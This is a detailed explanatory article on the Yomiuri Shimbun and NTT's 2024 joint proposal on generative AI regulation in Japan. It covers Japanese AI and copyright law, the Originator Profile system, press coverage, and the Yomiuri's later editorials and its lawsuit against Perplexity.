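# The Yomiuri Shimbun on AI regulation and its 2024 joint proposal with NTT

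## The newspaper, its partner and Japan's AI rules in early 2024

The Yomiuri Shimbun, founded in 1874, is Japan's largest daily newspaper. Its owner, Yomiuri Shimbun Holdings, is a private media company that also owns the Yomiuri Giants baseball team and is affiliated with the Nippon Television network. On 8 April 2024 the holding company and NTT, Japan's largest telecommunications group, published a joint proposal for legal limits on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request. Japan had no AI law at the time, although a group of lawyers had already outlined one for the governing party.

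### The Yomiuri and its editorials

The Yomiuri had a print circulation of 4,997,651 copies in June 2026, the newest audited figure, against 3,059,598 for its nearest rival, the Asahi Shimbun. Both numbers come from *新聞発行部数ランキング2026* (2026), a ranking on a Japanese advertising-trade blog that repeats the audit bureau's counts. The Yomiuri's circulation was higher when the joint proposal came out. Ponsford (2025), in *Biggest newspapers in the world*, gives 6.2 million copies for the morning edition, based on audited figures for 2023, the highest of any newspaper in the world. Circulation therefore fell by roughly a fifth in about three years. The Reuters Institute's *Japan* (2026), a country profile from June 2026, still gives nearly 6 million, which looks too high next to the audited count.

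The Reuters Institute also notes that the Yomiuri sells its digital edition only in a bundle with print. The company therefore depends on people paying for a newspaper, and any service that uses its articles to answer their questions for free threatens its business. This is a reason to look closely at its arguments about AI, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Readers who don't know Japanese usually encounter the Yomiuri's views in The Japan News, its English-language daily, which began in 1955 and was long called The Daily Yomiuri. The Japan News publishes translations of the Yomiuri's unsigned editorials. The Yomiuri's editorial board writes these to state the newspaper's position, rather than one writer's opinion as in a signed column.

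Unlike most papers, the Yomiuri publishes policy proposals in its own name, sometimes in great detail. The best-known example is a complete draft of a revised Japanese constitution, which it printed in 1994 and updated twice over the following decade. Its proposal for AI rules is consistent with this practice.

The Yomiuri is a conservative paper that supports the alliance with the United States, nuclear power and constitutional revision. It has long had influence with the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. Tsuneo Watanabe, who led the paper from 1991 and died in December 2024, was close to several prime ministers and tried in 2007 to broker a coalition between the LDP and the main opposition party. When Prime Minister Shinzo Abe was pressed in parliament in 2017 about his plans for the constitution, he told a questioner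 to read his interview in the Yomiuri. Because the paper is so close to the governing party, LDP politicians can't easily dismiss its calls for regulation as hostility to business.

### NTT and the study group

NTT (Nippon Telegraph and Telephone) ran Japan's telephone system as a state monopoly until it was privatised in 1985. In 2024 the government still held about a third of its shares, the minimum that the law on NTT then required. An LDP team had recommended in December 2023 that parliament repeal that law. NTT was thus lobbying the party about its own future in the same months it was working on AI policy.

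NTT also had an AI product to sell. It announced its language model, tsuzumi, in November 2023 and began selling it in March 2024, two weeks before the joint proposal. Even the larger version of tsuzumi has only 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), far fewer than the biggest American models, and NTT markets tsuzumi to businesses as cheap to run and good at Japanese. A company in this position may well benefit from rules that fall most heavily on very large models, most of which its American competitors make.

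In their press release *Yomiuri Shimbun, NTT Announce Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI* (2024), Yomiuri Shimbun and NTT date their joint study of how to govern generative AI to the autumn of 2023. They call the April text the "latest version" of their proposal, which implies that they meant to revise it. The Cyber Civilization Research Center at Keio University in Tokyo provided academic guidance. Keio University's notice *Contributed "Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI"* names two contributors, Professor Tatsuhiko Yamamoto and Project Associate Professor Tatsuya Kurosaka. Yamamoto is a constitutional lawyer who had argued for some years that the attention economy, in which services earn money by capturing and holding users' attention, damages people's capacity to make up their own minds. His influence probably explains why the companies list the attention economy first among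 their concerns, ahead of the more usual worries about accuracy or jobs.

### What rules Japan had

In early 2024, Japan had no AI statute and placed no binding duties on companies specifically for building or offering AI. Existing laws still applied to some harmful uses of the technology. A defamatory deepfake was still defamation, and election law already punished people who spread falsehoods about a candidate in order to defeat them.

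For those companies the government relied on soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that organisations are expected to follow but cannot be punished for ignoring. The main example is the AI Guidelines for Business, in which two ministries set out principles such as safety, fairness and transparency for developers, providers and business users of AI. The Cabinet Office describes the guidelines as Japan's unified guidance on AI governance and dates their publication to April 2024. On 11 April the LDP still described them as about to be published, so at the time of the Yomiuri and NTT's joint proposal businesses had a draft of the new guidelines and several older sets from different ministries.

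Hard law means binding rules that the state can enforce, for example with orders and penalties. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, is a clear example. Its fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Co-regulation falls between the two. The state sets the framework, and industry writes and applies the detailed rules within it. Japan already had a working model in its 2020 law on the transparency of digital platforms. Under that law, the government designates the largest online marketplaces and app stores. These companies devise their own procedures for treating sellers fairly, but they must report on them every year. The economy ministry then publishes an assessment.

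Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (2024) argued in *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a draft on legal governance for responsible AI, that Europe, the United States and China were all moving from soft to hard law while Japan lagged behind, still relying on guidelines. This was a fair description of Europe and China, but it overstated the shift in the United States. Their own slides show that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound only federal agencies, and that the penalties they cited for private companies were part of a proposed rule on reporting by cloud providers.

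### The 2018 copyright exception

Copyright was the one field where parliament had already legislated with machine learning in mind. It amended the Copyright Law in 2018, and since January 2019 Article 30-4 has allowed anyone to use a protected work without permission as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, or to let someone else enjoy them. The article lists data analysis as an example, and it is usually read as covering AI training because developers copy the works to extract statistical patterns, not to read them. The exception applies to commercial developers as well as researchers. It does not give copyright owners a general right to opt out, whereas EU law does for commercial data mining.

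The article permits use only to the extent necessary, and the exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the kind of work and how it is being used. This second condition is vague, and most of the Japanese argument about AI and copyright concerns it.

In March 2024 an advisory council of the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government body in charge of copyright, published its reading of these limits. Several of its points bear directly on newspapers:

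- A developer who trains a model in order to make it reproduce the creative expression of particular works has a purpose of enjoyment, at least in part, and so falls outside the exception.
- The same goes for a service that copies articles in order to repeat their expression in its answers. A separate article of the law permits only minor quotation of this kind alongside search results.
- Suppose a publisher blocks AI crawlers from its site and sells its archive as a database for analysis, or evidently plans to. A developer who gets round the block may then be causing the unreasonable harm that the statute excludes.
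- The exception does not protect output. If a model's answer is similar to an existing work and derives from it, the ordinary test for infringement applies.

The council's reading does not bind the courts, so a publisher who relied on it would still have to persuade a judge. In August 2023, well before that reading appeared, the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association joined other publishers' and photographers' bodies in a statement that said existing law did not adequately protect rights holders against generative AI and asked for a review. One argument for keeping the exception is that it gives Japanese developers legal certainty that many foreign competitors lack. Another is that a licensing rule might favour the companies rich enough to pay, which are mostly American.

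### The governing party's draft law and its white paper

The LDP was already discussing AI legislation when the joint proposal came out. It had set up a project team on AI in early 2023 under Masaki Taira, a member of the lower house. On 16 February 2024, more than seven weeks before the joint proposal, the team heard an outline for a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI".

Tonomura and colleagues, four practising lawyers and a law professor, wrote the outline. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), an English account by a law firm's research arm, describes it as a private proposal submitted to the team. The outline was not a bill, since its slides contain no statutory articles and leave many questions open, including the size of the fines. The government would designate developers whose AI foundation models, the large general models on which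 other products run, exceed a certain size or serve certain purposes. These developers would have seven duties, modelled on the voluntary commitments that American companies had made in 2023. For example, they would have to test high-risk systems for safety, protect unreleased models against theft and tell users when they are dealing with AI output. Companies or industry bodies would write the detailed standards, and developers would report regularly to the state or to a third party such as Japan's new AI Safety Institute. The state could demand information, inspect premises and punish developers that failed to report or to obey an order.

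This is co-regulation backed by penalties, and the slides name the digital platform law as the model. Tonomura and colleagues defended it with two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the international AI agreements offers a powerful model in Japan, and the government cannot find out what data went into it or how secure it is. In the other, something goes wrong with an American or European model, and the developer responds first to the regulators who can compel it to answer, so the Japanese government learns less, and later. The second scenario seems stronger because it doesn't require a bad actor, only a company with limited time that puts its legal obligations first.

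Reuters, citing Nikkei, reported that Japan's ruling party would ask the government for an AI law within 2024, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI (*Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*). Japan's parliament did not pass its AI Act until May 2025, and the act contained no penalties.

The Liberal Democratic Party set out its official position on 11 April 2024, three days after the joint proposal, in its second white paper on AI, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024). The paper's stated goal is to make Japan "the world's most AI-friendly country". The party argued that AI changes so fast, and comes in so many forms, that rigid rules will always lag behind it, and that companies can update their practices more quickly than parliament can amend a statute. It also argued that Japanese organisations were already slow to adopt AI, partly because they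 feared breaking some rule, and that a heavy law would make them slower. The party therefore wanted voluntary action under the guidelines to be the basis of Japanese policy.

In the same document, however, the LDP asked the government to create the minimum necessary legal framework for AI models that carry extremely large risks. It cited the February outline as a starting point and included a summary of it as an annex. The LDP, the Yomiuri and NTT therefore all supported at least some hard law on AI in Japan.

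The LDP's proposed law was aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, while Yomiuri Shimbun and NTT wanted strong restrictions in elections and security in particular. On elections, the party asked companies to act voluntarily against deceptive AI content in Japan, as twenty global firms had pledged to do at a meeting in Munich in February 2024. It left room for legislation on false information more generally and promised a set of measures by the summer. The two sides were further apart on copyright. The LDP praised the cultural council for keeping the existing law, while Yomiuri Shimbun and NTT thought the law might need changing.

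Some of this may reflect whom the party had heard from. An annex to the white paper lists 33 meetings of the project team from April 2023 to March 2024. The speakers included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but no newspapers. NTT spoke in November 2023 about developing AI models.

### The Yomiuri's warnings of 2023

The Yomiuri had its own reasons to worry about elections and false information. In early November 2023 a fake video of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, in which he seemed to make vulgar remarks, drew more than two million views on the social network X. Its maker had used generative AI to imitate Kishida's voice. To make the video look credible, the maker had also added the logo of a news programme on Nippon Television, a company in the Yomiuri's own group, without the company's consent. The damage was slight, since few viewers can have believed the crude joke, but a more careful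 forgery in the last days of a campaign could do more.

The following month, The Yomiuri Shimbun returned to the subject in an editorial that The Wall Street Journal later quoted in its report on the joint proposal. As companies rushed to release new AI products, the Yomiuri warned that AI models could teach people to make weapons or spread discriminatory ideas, and that convincing fake videos of politicians were a danger. The study group with NTT had been at work since the autumn, so the editorial is weak evidence of independent support for the proposal. It does show that the newspaper had publicly raised both of the proposal's main themes, elections and security, before its parent company asked for laws on them.

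## What the April 2024 joint proposal says and how it was received

The joint proposal is a few pages of bullet points, with no footnotes, statistics or case studies. NTT's English edition, *Joint Proposal on Shaping Generative AI*, opens with a diagnosis of the technology, then makes three points about what to do, and ends with a short outlook.

### The diagnosis

The two companies begin with generative AI's strengths. People can use it in everyday language without learning to program, and it is good for summaries because readers can fairly easily check them against the original. The companies expect it to raise productivity "to a certain degree". The praise for summaries is surprising from a newspaper publisher, since people may read a summary instead of the article.

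Their main worry is that nobody can guarantee the accuracy of the output, yet anyone can use it and it is easy to understand. From there they reach the worst case in four steps:

1. Generative AI "lies with confidence", and people are "easily fooled".
2. Journalists and academics check facts carefully because they receive payment or some other reward for it. Generative AI may destroy those rewards.
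3. People grow distrustful of one another, nobody has a reason to guarantee that information is reliable, and trust in society as a whole suffers.
4. In the worst case, democracy and social order collapse, "resulting in wars".

The first step is the best supported. Anyone who used a chatbot in 2024 could see it make things up, although the companies cite no evidence of how often people believed it. For the second step, they say that data scraping infringes rights but don't explain how it reduces a publisher's income. Presumably the publisher loses readers and subscribers. The Yomiuri later made a similar complaint in its lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity.

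The third step is plausible, but readers surrounded by fakes may instead come to value a trusted name more, which would raise the reward for accuracy. The companies don't consider this possibility. They assert the fourth step in a single sentence, without explaining how distrust would lead to war.

Yomiuri and NTT also warn that if generative AI runs out of control, people may reject AI as a whole, which could lower productivity because AI is "already indispensable to society". This second danger got less attention. It gives NTT, which sells AI, its own reason to want limits on the technology.

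### AI and the attention economy

The companies first argue that the attention economy stems from the basic design of computers, which treats the individual as the unit of use. They say this excessive focus on individuals has produced unhealthy "information spaces" and damaged people's dignity, and that generative AI is likely to make both problems worse.

The joint proposal doesn't explain how this would happen. The most likely mechanism is the lower cost of producing stories. A website that earns money per view could once publish only as many sensational stories as its writers could produce, but with generative AI it can publish thousands, in versions tailored to different readers.

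The companies also claim that AI and the attention economy have "already damaged" autonomy and dignity, again without giving an example. As a remedy, they hope that concepts such as "information health" will become established. Their adviser Yamamoto had developed this idea with the computer scientist Fujio Toriumi by analogy with a balanced diet. They also call for short-term rules on AI and the attention economy but describe none, and they don't mention limits on targeted advertising or recommendation algorithms.

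### Elections, security, schools and copyright

The demand that made the news is in the second point. The companies argue that "unconditional application" of generative AI to elections and security could cause enormous and irreversible damage, so these areas need hard law. In the outlook, they describe this as creating zones of AI use. As with zoning in town planning, the law would strongly restrict the technology in certain places without banning it.

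Yomiuri and NTT don't say what the restrictions would forbid. A law on elections could ban only fake videos of candidates, or it could also stop parties from drafting leaflets with AI or chatbots from answering questions about a manifesto. "Security" is even broader, and might cover foreign propaganda, military use or the choice of AI supplier in government offices. The companies also don't say whether the duties would fall on developers, platforms, parties or users, and they mention no penalties. The lawyers' outline of February 2024 was specific about both duties and penalties.

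Yomiuri and NTT ask for less on the other subjects. In schools, especially in compulsory education, they want "careful measures" that weigh AI's benefits against its drawbacks. They want copyright protection "adapted to the times" and enforceable in practice, but without excessive restrictions on developing and using generative AI. They don't name the 2018 copyright exception or choose between a licensing rule and a right to opt out. This looks like a compromise between a publisher that wants payment for its articles and a company that trains language models.

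### Originator Profile

The companies add that laws alone won't be enough and that technology such as Originator Profile (OP) must support them. OP attaches verifiable information about the publisher to web content. Its developers describe two components in *Originator Profile 技術のご紹介* (2024), a technical introduction. The profile is a digital identity that records who a publisher is. A "content attestation" ties a particular piece of content to that profile. The system works as follows:

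1. A publisher applies for a profile with proof that it exists, such as its company registration and domain name. A third party, for example an industry association, is supposed to confirm the details before the profile goes into a registry.
2. When the publisher puts an article online, a server adds a digital signature to it.
3. Software in the reader's browser checks the signature and shows who runs the site, who produced the article and who delivered the advertisement beside it. The reader can also see whether anyone has altered the content.

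*日本新聞媒體擁有編制龐大的編輯室和巨大的印刷量*, in the Taiwanese newsletter 卓越新聞電子報 (2026), points out that OP verifies where an article came from, not whether it is true. An article containing a newspaper's honest mistake would still carry a valid signature.

The Originator Profile Collaborative Innovation Partnership, a consortium chaired by Keio University professor Jun Murai, has run the project since December 2022. A member list from around the start of 2024, published by Jiji Press, includes the Yomiuri, NTT, the Asahi, the public broadcaster NHK, the advertising group Dentsu and News Corp. The partnership's registered address is the Yomiuri's Tokyo headquarters. In 2023 the Yomiuri's managing editor spoke at a world publishers' congress in Taipei, and *Originator Profile* (Vijay, 2023) reported on the project for the organisers.

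Kurosaka, one of the two Keio academics named as the joint proposal's secretariat, had also been the partnership's secretary-general since 2022, according to his slides, *自治体デジタル倫理原則とOP憲章* (2024). The companies therefore recommended a system they helped to run, and they did not disclose this in the proposal.

By March 2026 the partnership listed 17 organisations with OP on their public websites, mostly newspapers but also the prefectures of Aichi and Tottori. Its report to the communications ministry, *「Originator Profile」の開発と社会実装* (2026), divides them into two groups. On eight sites, including the Mainichi's, OP verified only who ran the site. The other nine, including the Yomiuri's and the Asahi's, had also started signing individual pages, though some had not finished.

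Ordinary readers could not yet see the information because the browser extension that displays it was not available to the public. The partnership regarded the extension as a tool for engineers. The third-party check was not yet in place either, so the partnership did the certifying itself, under placeholder names such as "fictitious verification bureau". Several industry bodies had informally agreed to take over the certifying.

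The partnership also tested OP in advertising, where it hopes to move money away from disreputable sites. The results, which are provisional, were mixed:

| Measure | OP trial | Japanese average |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements shown beside unsuitable content | 3.81% | 5.44% |
| Advertisements actually visible on screen | 69.82% | 50.80% |
| Visits that did not come from humans | 4.72% | 1.4% |

The partnership suspects that AI crawlers caused the poor third figure, because the trial coincided with a general election. The good first figure doesn't prove much either, because all the participating sites belonged to newspapers and would probably have been safe places to advertise without OP.

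Progress since then has been gradual. 卓越新聞電子報 reports that in September 2026 the partnership's deputy secretary-general was aiming for 50 organisations by early 2027, and conceded that OP doesn't work on social media and needs technology platforms' support. The advertising-measurement firm IAS Japan joined the next month, according to Media Innovation's *IAS Japan、「Originator Profile技術研究組合」に参画 コンテンツの真正性検証へ* (2026). The gap on social media matters most for elections. The fake Kishida video of 2023 spread on X, where viewers could not have used OP to check its origin.

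### Soft law first, and a firm in the middle

The third point, on governance, is more cautious than the first two. The companies admire how the European Union fitted its AI Act into a wider set of data laws, but they think Japan has no such strategy and would need a long time to develop one. They concede that narrower rules would also be difficult to introduce immediately. For now, they therefore want stronger soft law with a co-regulatory approach, which governments and companies can revise quickly as the technology changes. For the risk areas of elections and security, however, they want hard law "without hesitation".

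They also propose protecting users through an arrangement they call "B2B2X". The first B is the business that supplies the AI, the second is the business that offers it to the public or to other companies, and X is the user. The second business would "reduce and absorb" the user's risks.

The companies give no example, but NTT's group now sells a service that fits the pattern. In October 2026 the clippings company ELNET and NTT Docomo Business launched ELNET AI for corporate customers. It draws on ten years of licensed articles from 47 newspapers and a news agency, and pays publishers according to how much their articles contribute to the answers (Kuon, 2026, *ELNETとNTTドコモビジネス、新聞47紙を横断する生成AIを正式提供 記事貢献度に応じ収益還元*). A customer using a general chatbot for the same research might worry about the copyright in its sources, a risk ELNET and NTT Docomo Business have dealt with through licences. The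 licences don't settle who pays if an answer is wrong and the customer loses money.

A middle firm can also screen uses in advance. NTT (2025) reported to the OECD that it sorts its AI uses into prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk classes. B2B2X gives users a company in their own country to complain to. But the middle firm often can't inspect the model it resells, and small firms may be unable to bear the liability. The arrangement would favour large intermediaries such as NTT, which is one of the largest in Japan.

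Finally, the companies want several AIs "of equal rank" that keep each other in check, so that nobody depends on just one. A voter could, for instance, ask three assistants how a candidate had voted on a tax bill and look up the record if the answers differed. This would catch some errors, though not those that all three models had learned from the same web pages. Having several AIs would also leave room in the market for smaller models such as NTT's tsuzumi.

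### The Japanese and English versions

Foreign journalists mostly worked from the English edition, which differs in places from the Japanese text.

| Japanese | Literal meaning | English edition |
|---|---|---|
| 必要ではないか | "are they not necessary?" | "This implies a need" |
| 個人の情報発信 | individuals' publishing of information | "dissemination of personal information" |
| 現状では | at present | missing from the heading on control |
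| 部分的な規制 | partial regulation | "individual regulations" |
| 共同規制 | co-regulation | "joint regulations", in the outlook |

The worst mistake is in the second row. In the Japanese version, the companies want copyright reform to take account of ordinary people who publish things themselves, such as bloggers, but the English phrase suggests the spread of private data.

The first row concerns the key sentence about hard law for elections and security. The Japanese version phrases it as a question, a common way to make a polite suggestion in policy documents, and is softer than the English. Elsewhere in the Japanese, however, the companies state flatly that such legislation is necessary and should come without hesitation.

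More importantly, the English translation of the same sentence obscures when strong legal limits would be needed. In Japanese, the argument is that society will need them, at least in elections and security, if it keeps failing to govern generative AI. The translator moved "at least" and added an "or", so that there seem to be two separate conditions.

Similarly, the Japanese heading says that people cannot fully control generative AI "at present", while the English heading omits "at present". In the outlook, however, both versions say without qualification that humans cannot fully control the technology.

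### The press reports

Peter Landers of The Wall Street Journal wrote the fullest report, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished as *Social Order Could Collapse in AI Era, Two Top Japan Companies Say*. He called the joint proposal a "manifesto" and saw it as a sign that America's allies were growing worried about AI programs from American companies.

Landers began by saying that the companies wanted "speedy legislation". That is fair for elections and security, where they want measures "immediately", but misleading for the rest. The Japanese outlook lists three stages in order: first rules and co-regulation led by the media and industry, then effective technology, and only then changes to the law. This list comes directly after the passage on copyright, so it may apply only to copyright. But the third point also puts soft law first, as a general approach. None of the measures has a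 deadline, even those on elections and security.

Morris's (2024) Fortune article, *Social order could collapse, resulting in wars*, also put the worst case in its headline but gave a better account of the plan. It reported that legal reform would take time, that the companies wanted industry rules first, and that they considered AI indispensable. The Register's *AI could crash democracy and cause wars, warns Japan's NTT* was more sceptical. It described an "apocalyptic warning" and wrote that the companies "alleged" the danger of war. BTW Media's *NTT warns AI may undermine democracy and lead to wars* also used the word "apocalyptic" but mentioned soft law.

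The telecoms press was friendlier. Total Telecom's *Democracy and social order could collapse, NTT issues warning over GenAI* called NTT's position "sensible". It also wrongly reported that the companies had demanded compulsory lessons about AI and labels for AI-generated content. The first claim misread the passage on compulsory education. As for the second, OP identifies the publisher rather than labelling AI-generated content. TelecomTV's *How serious is the GenAI threat to society?* was neutral and the only one of these reports to highlight the role of the firm in the middle.

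Most of these headlines named NTT and left out the Yomiuri, so the newspaper got less attention abroad than its partner. The joint proposal drew little visible debate in Japan, and no Japanese academic, politician or company seems to have publicly criticized it under their own name.

### Objections

The Register's wording in effect accuses the companies of alarmism. The companies can answer that they wrote of a "concern" about a "worst-case scenario" and acknowledged the benefits of AI in the same document. An NTT spokesman told Landers that the company works with American technology firms and sees valuable uses for generative AI, but that malicious use to manipulate public opinion carries particular risks. His claim about manipulation is much narrower and much easier to defend than the warning about the collapse of social order.

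Later evidence partly supports the narrower claim, showing a real risk but not the irreversible damage that the companies feared. The OECD's *AI-Driven Foreign Election Interference Prompts Japanese Government Response* (2025), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, summarises reports that foreign actors used generative AI and bots to spread misinformation during Japan's upper house election of July 2025. Taira, by then the digital minister, acknowledged the threat and raised the possibility of new legislation. The monitor classed the case as a hazard, not an incident, because the reporting showed no actual harm.

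Landers made a limited complaint about vagueness, noting that the companies said AI had already damaged human dignity "without giving specifics". The joint proposal's most serious weakness is that it doesn't say what the law would ban, and no named critic appears to have pressed that point. Parliament can't debate a restriction until someone describes it, and politicians could claim to have met the demand with almost any election law.

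The vagueness makes the problem of free speech harder. Landers observed that democratic governments were struggling to regulate AI-powered speech because of constitutional protections. The companies put liberty first among their values and present legal limits as a way to keep public debate healthy, but they don't discuss the speakers whom those limits would restrain. Japan's constitution guarantees freedom of expression and forbids censorship. A broad ban on AI in campaigns could prohibit satire or stop a small party from using AI to translate its leaflets. A ban on fake recordings meant to deceive voters would be easier to justify, and the joint proposal is compatible with either.

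The press didn't raise the signatories' commercial interests as an objection. Landers and TelecomTV mentioned tsuzumi without drawing any conclusion. But almost every concrete suggestion would help one of the two companies. Stronger copyright would help the Yomiuri, and B2B2X would help NTT. OP would help publishers in general. The partnership promises to guide advertising from fake-news sites to "quality" publishers in *Trusted web advertising system with OP*, a presentation on the prime minister's office website. According to its 2025 report to the ministry, the partnership issues profiles only to organisations that have a publishing policy and the governance to enforce it. That test is easy for established newspapers but probably too hard for a lone blogger, even though the Japanese text shows concern for individuals who publish.

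This doesn't make the proposals wrong, since readers would also gain from knowing who published an article. The demand for hard law in elections is the least self-serving, because neither company would obviously profit from it, and it is also the least developed.

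## The Yomiuri's editorials, reporting and lawsuit since 2024

The government sent its AI bill to parliament at the end of February 2025. After that, the Yomiuri's editorials dealt less with elections and national security, the joint proposal's main subjects, and more with fraud, copyright and, by the end of the year, AI made in Japan.

### The March 2025 editorial on the AI bill

The Yomiuri's main complaint in The Japan News' *AI Bill* (2025) was about enforcement. Under the bill, the government would investigate cases of people using AI for crimes or other wrongdoing, and give the developer guidance and advice if its product was at fault. According to the Yomiuri, some LDP members wanted penalties for unscrupulous developers, but the government decided against including any. "Without any enforceable measures, will development companies follow the government's guidance?" the newspaper asked.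 It called the bill insufficient and wanted parliament to consider amending it.

How well informal guidance works probably depends on the company. Japanese ministries have long governed this way, and large firms usually comply because they have to deal with the same officials again. But guidance gives the government little influence over a foreign developer with no business in Japan, or over someone who releases a free model anonymously.

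The Yomiuri gave two examples of such harm. Swindlers had flooded social media with investment advertisements that used AI to imitate famous people. A public consultation on the government's energy plan had also drawn a record 40,000 submissions, and the newspaper wrote that about 4,000 of them apparently came from opponents of nuclear power who had produced them with AI and sent them in bulk.

The second example is weaker than it looks. The Yomiuri, which supports nuclear power, didn't explain how anyone had identified the 4,000. The sentence it quoted as typical, "We do not approve of the resumption of operations", takes a few seconds to write by hand, and campaigners were sending ministries identical letters long before chatbots existed. It's also unclear what penalizing developers would achieve, since no developer could reasonably block a chatbot from writing that sentence. Consultations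 aren't votes, so 4,000 copies of one argument should count for no more than one. The copies do waste officials' time, but the ministry could filter out duplicates.

### Is the 2018 copyright exception to blame?

At the end of the editorial, the Yomiuri called the 2018 copyright exception "the main cause of these problems". The exception lets developers train AI on protected works without permission. It could be the main cause only if it gave developers data they couldn't otherwise have used and the swindlers relied on models trained on that data.

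Neither step is convincing. Most of the popular models come from American companies, which trained them largely outside Japan, where Japanese copyright law generally doesn't apply. The timing also fits poorly, because the 2018 amendment broadened an exception for text and data mining that Ueno, in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, traces to 2009.

Copyright also covers only part of the harm. It protects works, not a person's face or voice. Japanese courts protect celebrities against the commercial use of their likeness under a separate right of publicity, and taking money by deception is fraud whatever tool the swindler uses. If an AI image copies somebody's work, the ordinary rules on infringement already apply. The copyright owner can then claim damages and an injunction, and the offender faces criminal penalties, according to a presentation on Japanese law published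 by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

A narrower version of the claim would be easier to defend. The exception does make it cheaper to build models in Japan that can imitate Japanese artists and writers, and it weakens publishers' bargaining position. These are complaints about who gets paid, but the Yomiuri combined them with a complaint about fraud and didn't tell the editorial's readers that newspapers would gain from changing the law.

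The newspaper's reporting on the same bill was much plainer. The Japan News' *Japan’s House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025) covered the final vote in the upper house that May. It listed the five parties in favour, including the main opposition party, and described the new cabinet-level headquarters for AI and the government's power to investigate companies and publish their names. It offered no criticism and did not mention that the bill lacked penalties, which readers needed to know and which had been the Yomiuri's main objection in March.

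### The suit against Perplexity

On 7 August 2025 the Yomiuri sued Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court. Perplexity's search service answers questions in full sentences, using material it collects from websites. According to *Japan’s largest newspaper, Yomiuri Shimbun, sues AI startup Perplexity for copyright violations* (Deck, 2025), this was the first copyright case a major Japanese news publisher had brought against an AI company. Using its server logs, the Yomiuri counted 119,467 articles that Perplexity had accessed between February and June. It asked for nearly $15 million, or about $125 an article, and for an order to stop the copying.

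The suit rests on two rights in the Copyright Law. The right of reproduction covers copies that Perplexity makes and stores on its own servers, and the right to transmit a work to the public covers the answers it sends to users. Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, add that the Asahi and Nikkei jointly sued Perplexity that month, alleging that it ignored their instructions to crawlers and gave false answers under their names, which the newspapers call unfair competition.

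The server logs are good evidence for the first claim but not for the second, because they record what Perplexity fetched, and the right to transmit depends on what it showed its users. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so an answer that reports an election result in new words doesn't infringe, even if the facts came from the Yomiuri. An answer that repeats several of a reporter's sentences could infringe, and the newspaper will presumably have to show the court enough answers like that.

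The 2018 exception probably won't cover Perplexity's copies if the court follows the cultural agency's council, which read the exception as excluding services that repeat the expression of articles. Perplexity could still argue that it uses articles mainly for their facts, or that its quotations are minor enough to fall under the separate rule on search services. Tosaki and colleagues treated both cases as open, and there seems to have been no judgment since.

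In court the Yomiuri argues that existing law already forbids what Perplexity does, but in its editorials it calls on parliament to revise that law. The two positions are compatible, because the law may still need reform if newspapers must spend years in litigation to enforce their rights. Still, a win for the Yomiuri would make it harder to claim that Japan's copyright law leaves newspapers defenceless against AI search, while a defeat would help its case for new legislation.

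### The newspaper association's demands

The Yomiuri also belongs to the Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association, which has repeatedly pressed for new laws in government consultations. In December 2024 the association told the Cabinet Office that the existing approach of protecting intellectual property through a flexible mix of law, technology and contracts was barely working. It asked for a new legal framework, including changes to the Copyright Law.

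The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Newspaper body submits public comment to Japanese government* (2024) reported this accurately, but only from the association's side. The report quoted no AI developer or official and didn't mention that the Yomiuri was a member. It also repeated without comment the association's claim that unregulated data collection "undeniably" makes it easier to spread false information. The association proposed that developers use high-quality data with the owners' consent. This might well improve accuracy, but so would letting them use newspaper articles for free, so concern for accuracy is little help in deciding who should pay for the data.

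The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (2025) gave its reasoning more fully in November 2025, when it commented on the outline of the government's AI Basic Plan. It said that publishers spend the income from their articles on further reporting, and that "zero-click" searches break this cycle because people read an AI's answer and never visit the site it came from. As a result, it argued, newspapers do less reporting and the public's right to know suffers. This explanation supplies a step that the joint proposal had left out, though the association gave no figures for lost visits or income.

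Its specific requests were more practical:

- If the government builds datasets for training AI, it should get the owners' consent and pay them.
- When public bodies buy AI, they should check whether the developer has cleared the rights to its data.
- Copyright owners should be able to find out whether a developer has used their work.
- Developers should have to disclose what is necessary, not merely what is "technically possible".

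The association doubted that soft law would achieve this. It argued that some companies, mainly foreign ones, already ignored the cultural agency's guidance and would probably ignore another voluntary text too. It also complained that the government had allowed less than a week for comments.

A month later the association made a clearer legal demand. Jiji Press' *Japan News Media Assn Calls for Protecting Content from AI* reported that it wanted the Copyright Law to oblige AI companies to respect a publisher's refusal of access. This is a much smaller demand than requiring developers to license everything, and it is closer to the right to opt out that European law gives copyright owners. Jiji Press' *Japan News Media Assn Urges Rules on AI Search Services* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the association called for rules on AI search itself, because it thought these services were structurally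 prone to collecting content without permission. A binding right to refuse would also have a drawback for readers, because if most Japanese newspapers used it, AI answers about Japan would depend more on sources that don't check their facts.

### The October 2025 editorial and the government's case

In October 2025 the government published the outline of its AI Basic Plan, which repeated the LDP's 2024 goal of making Japan the world's most AI-friendly country. The Yomiuri responded with an editorial, *Aren't AI risks being downplayed too much?* (2025), which called for discussion of "firm legal regulations". It pointed again to fake investment advertisements, and also to sexual images made from photographs of children. The newspaper wrote that the outline acknowledged many people's unease about AI but had too few concrete measures to address the risks.

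The Yomiuri repeated its copyright argument in a milder form. In March it had called the 2018 exception "the main cause", and now it asked whether the exception could be "a major cause". This may be only a matter of style, as Japanese editorials often phrase opinions as questions. But the newspaper did change its remedy. It now wanted a rule against creating fake images, either in the Copyright Law or in a new statute, which would address the harm directly and needn't affect AI training.

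Neither this editorial nor the one in March mentioned elections or national security.

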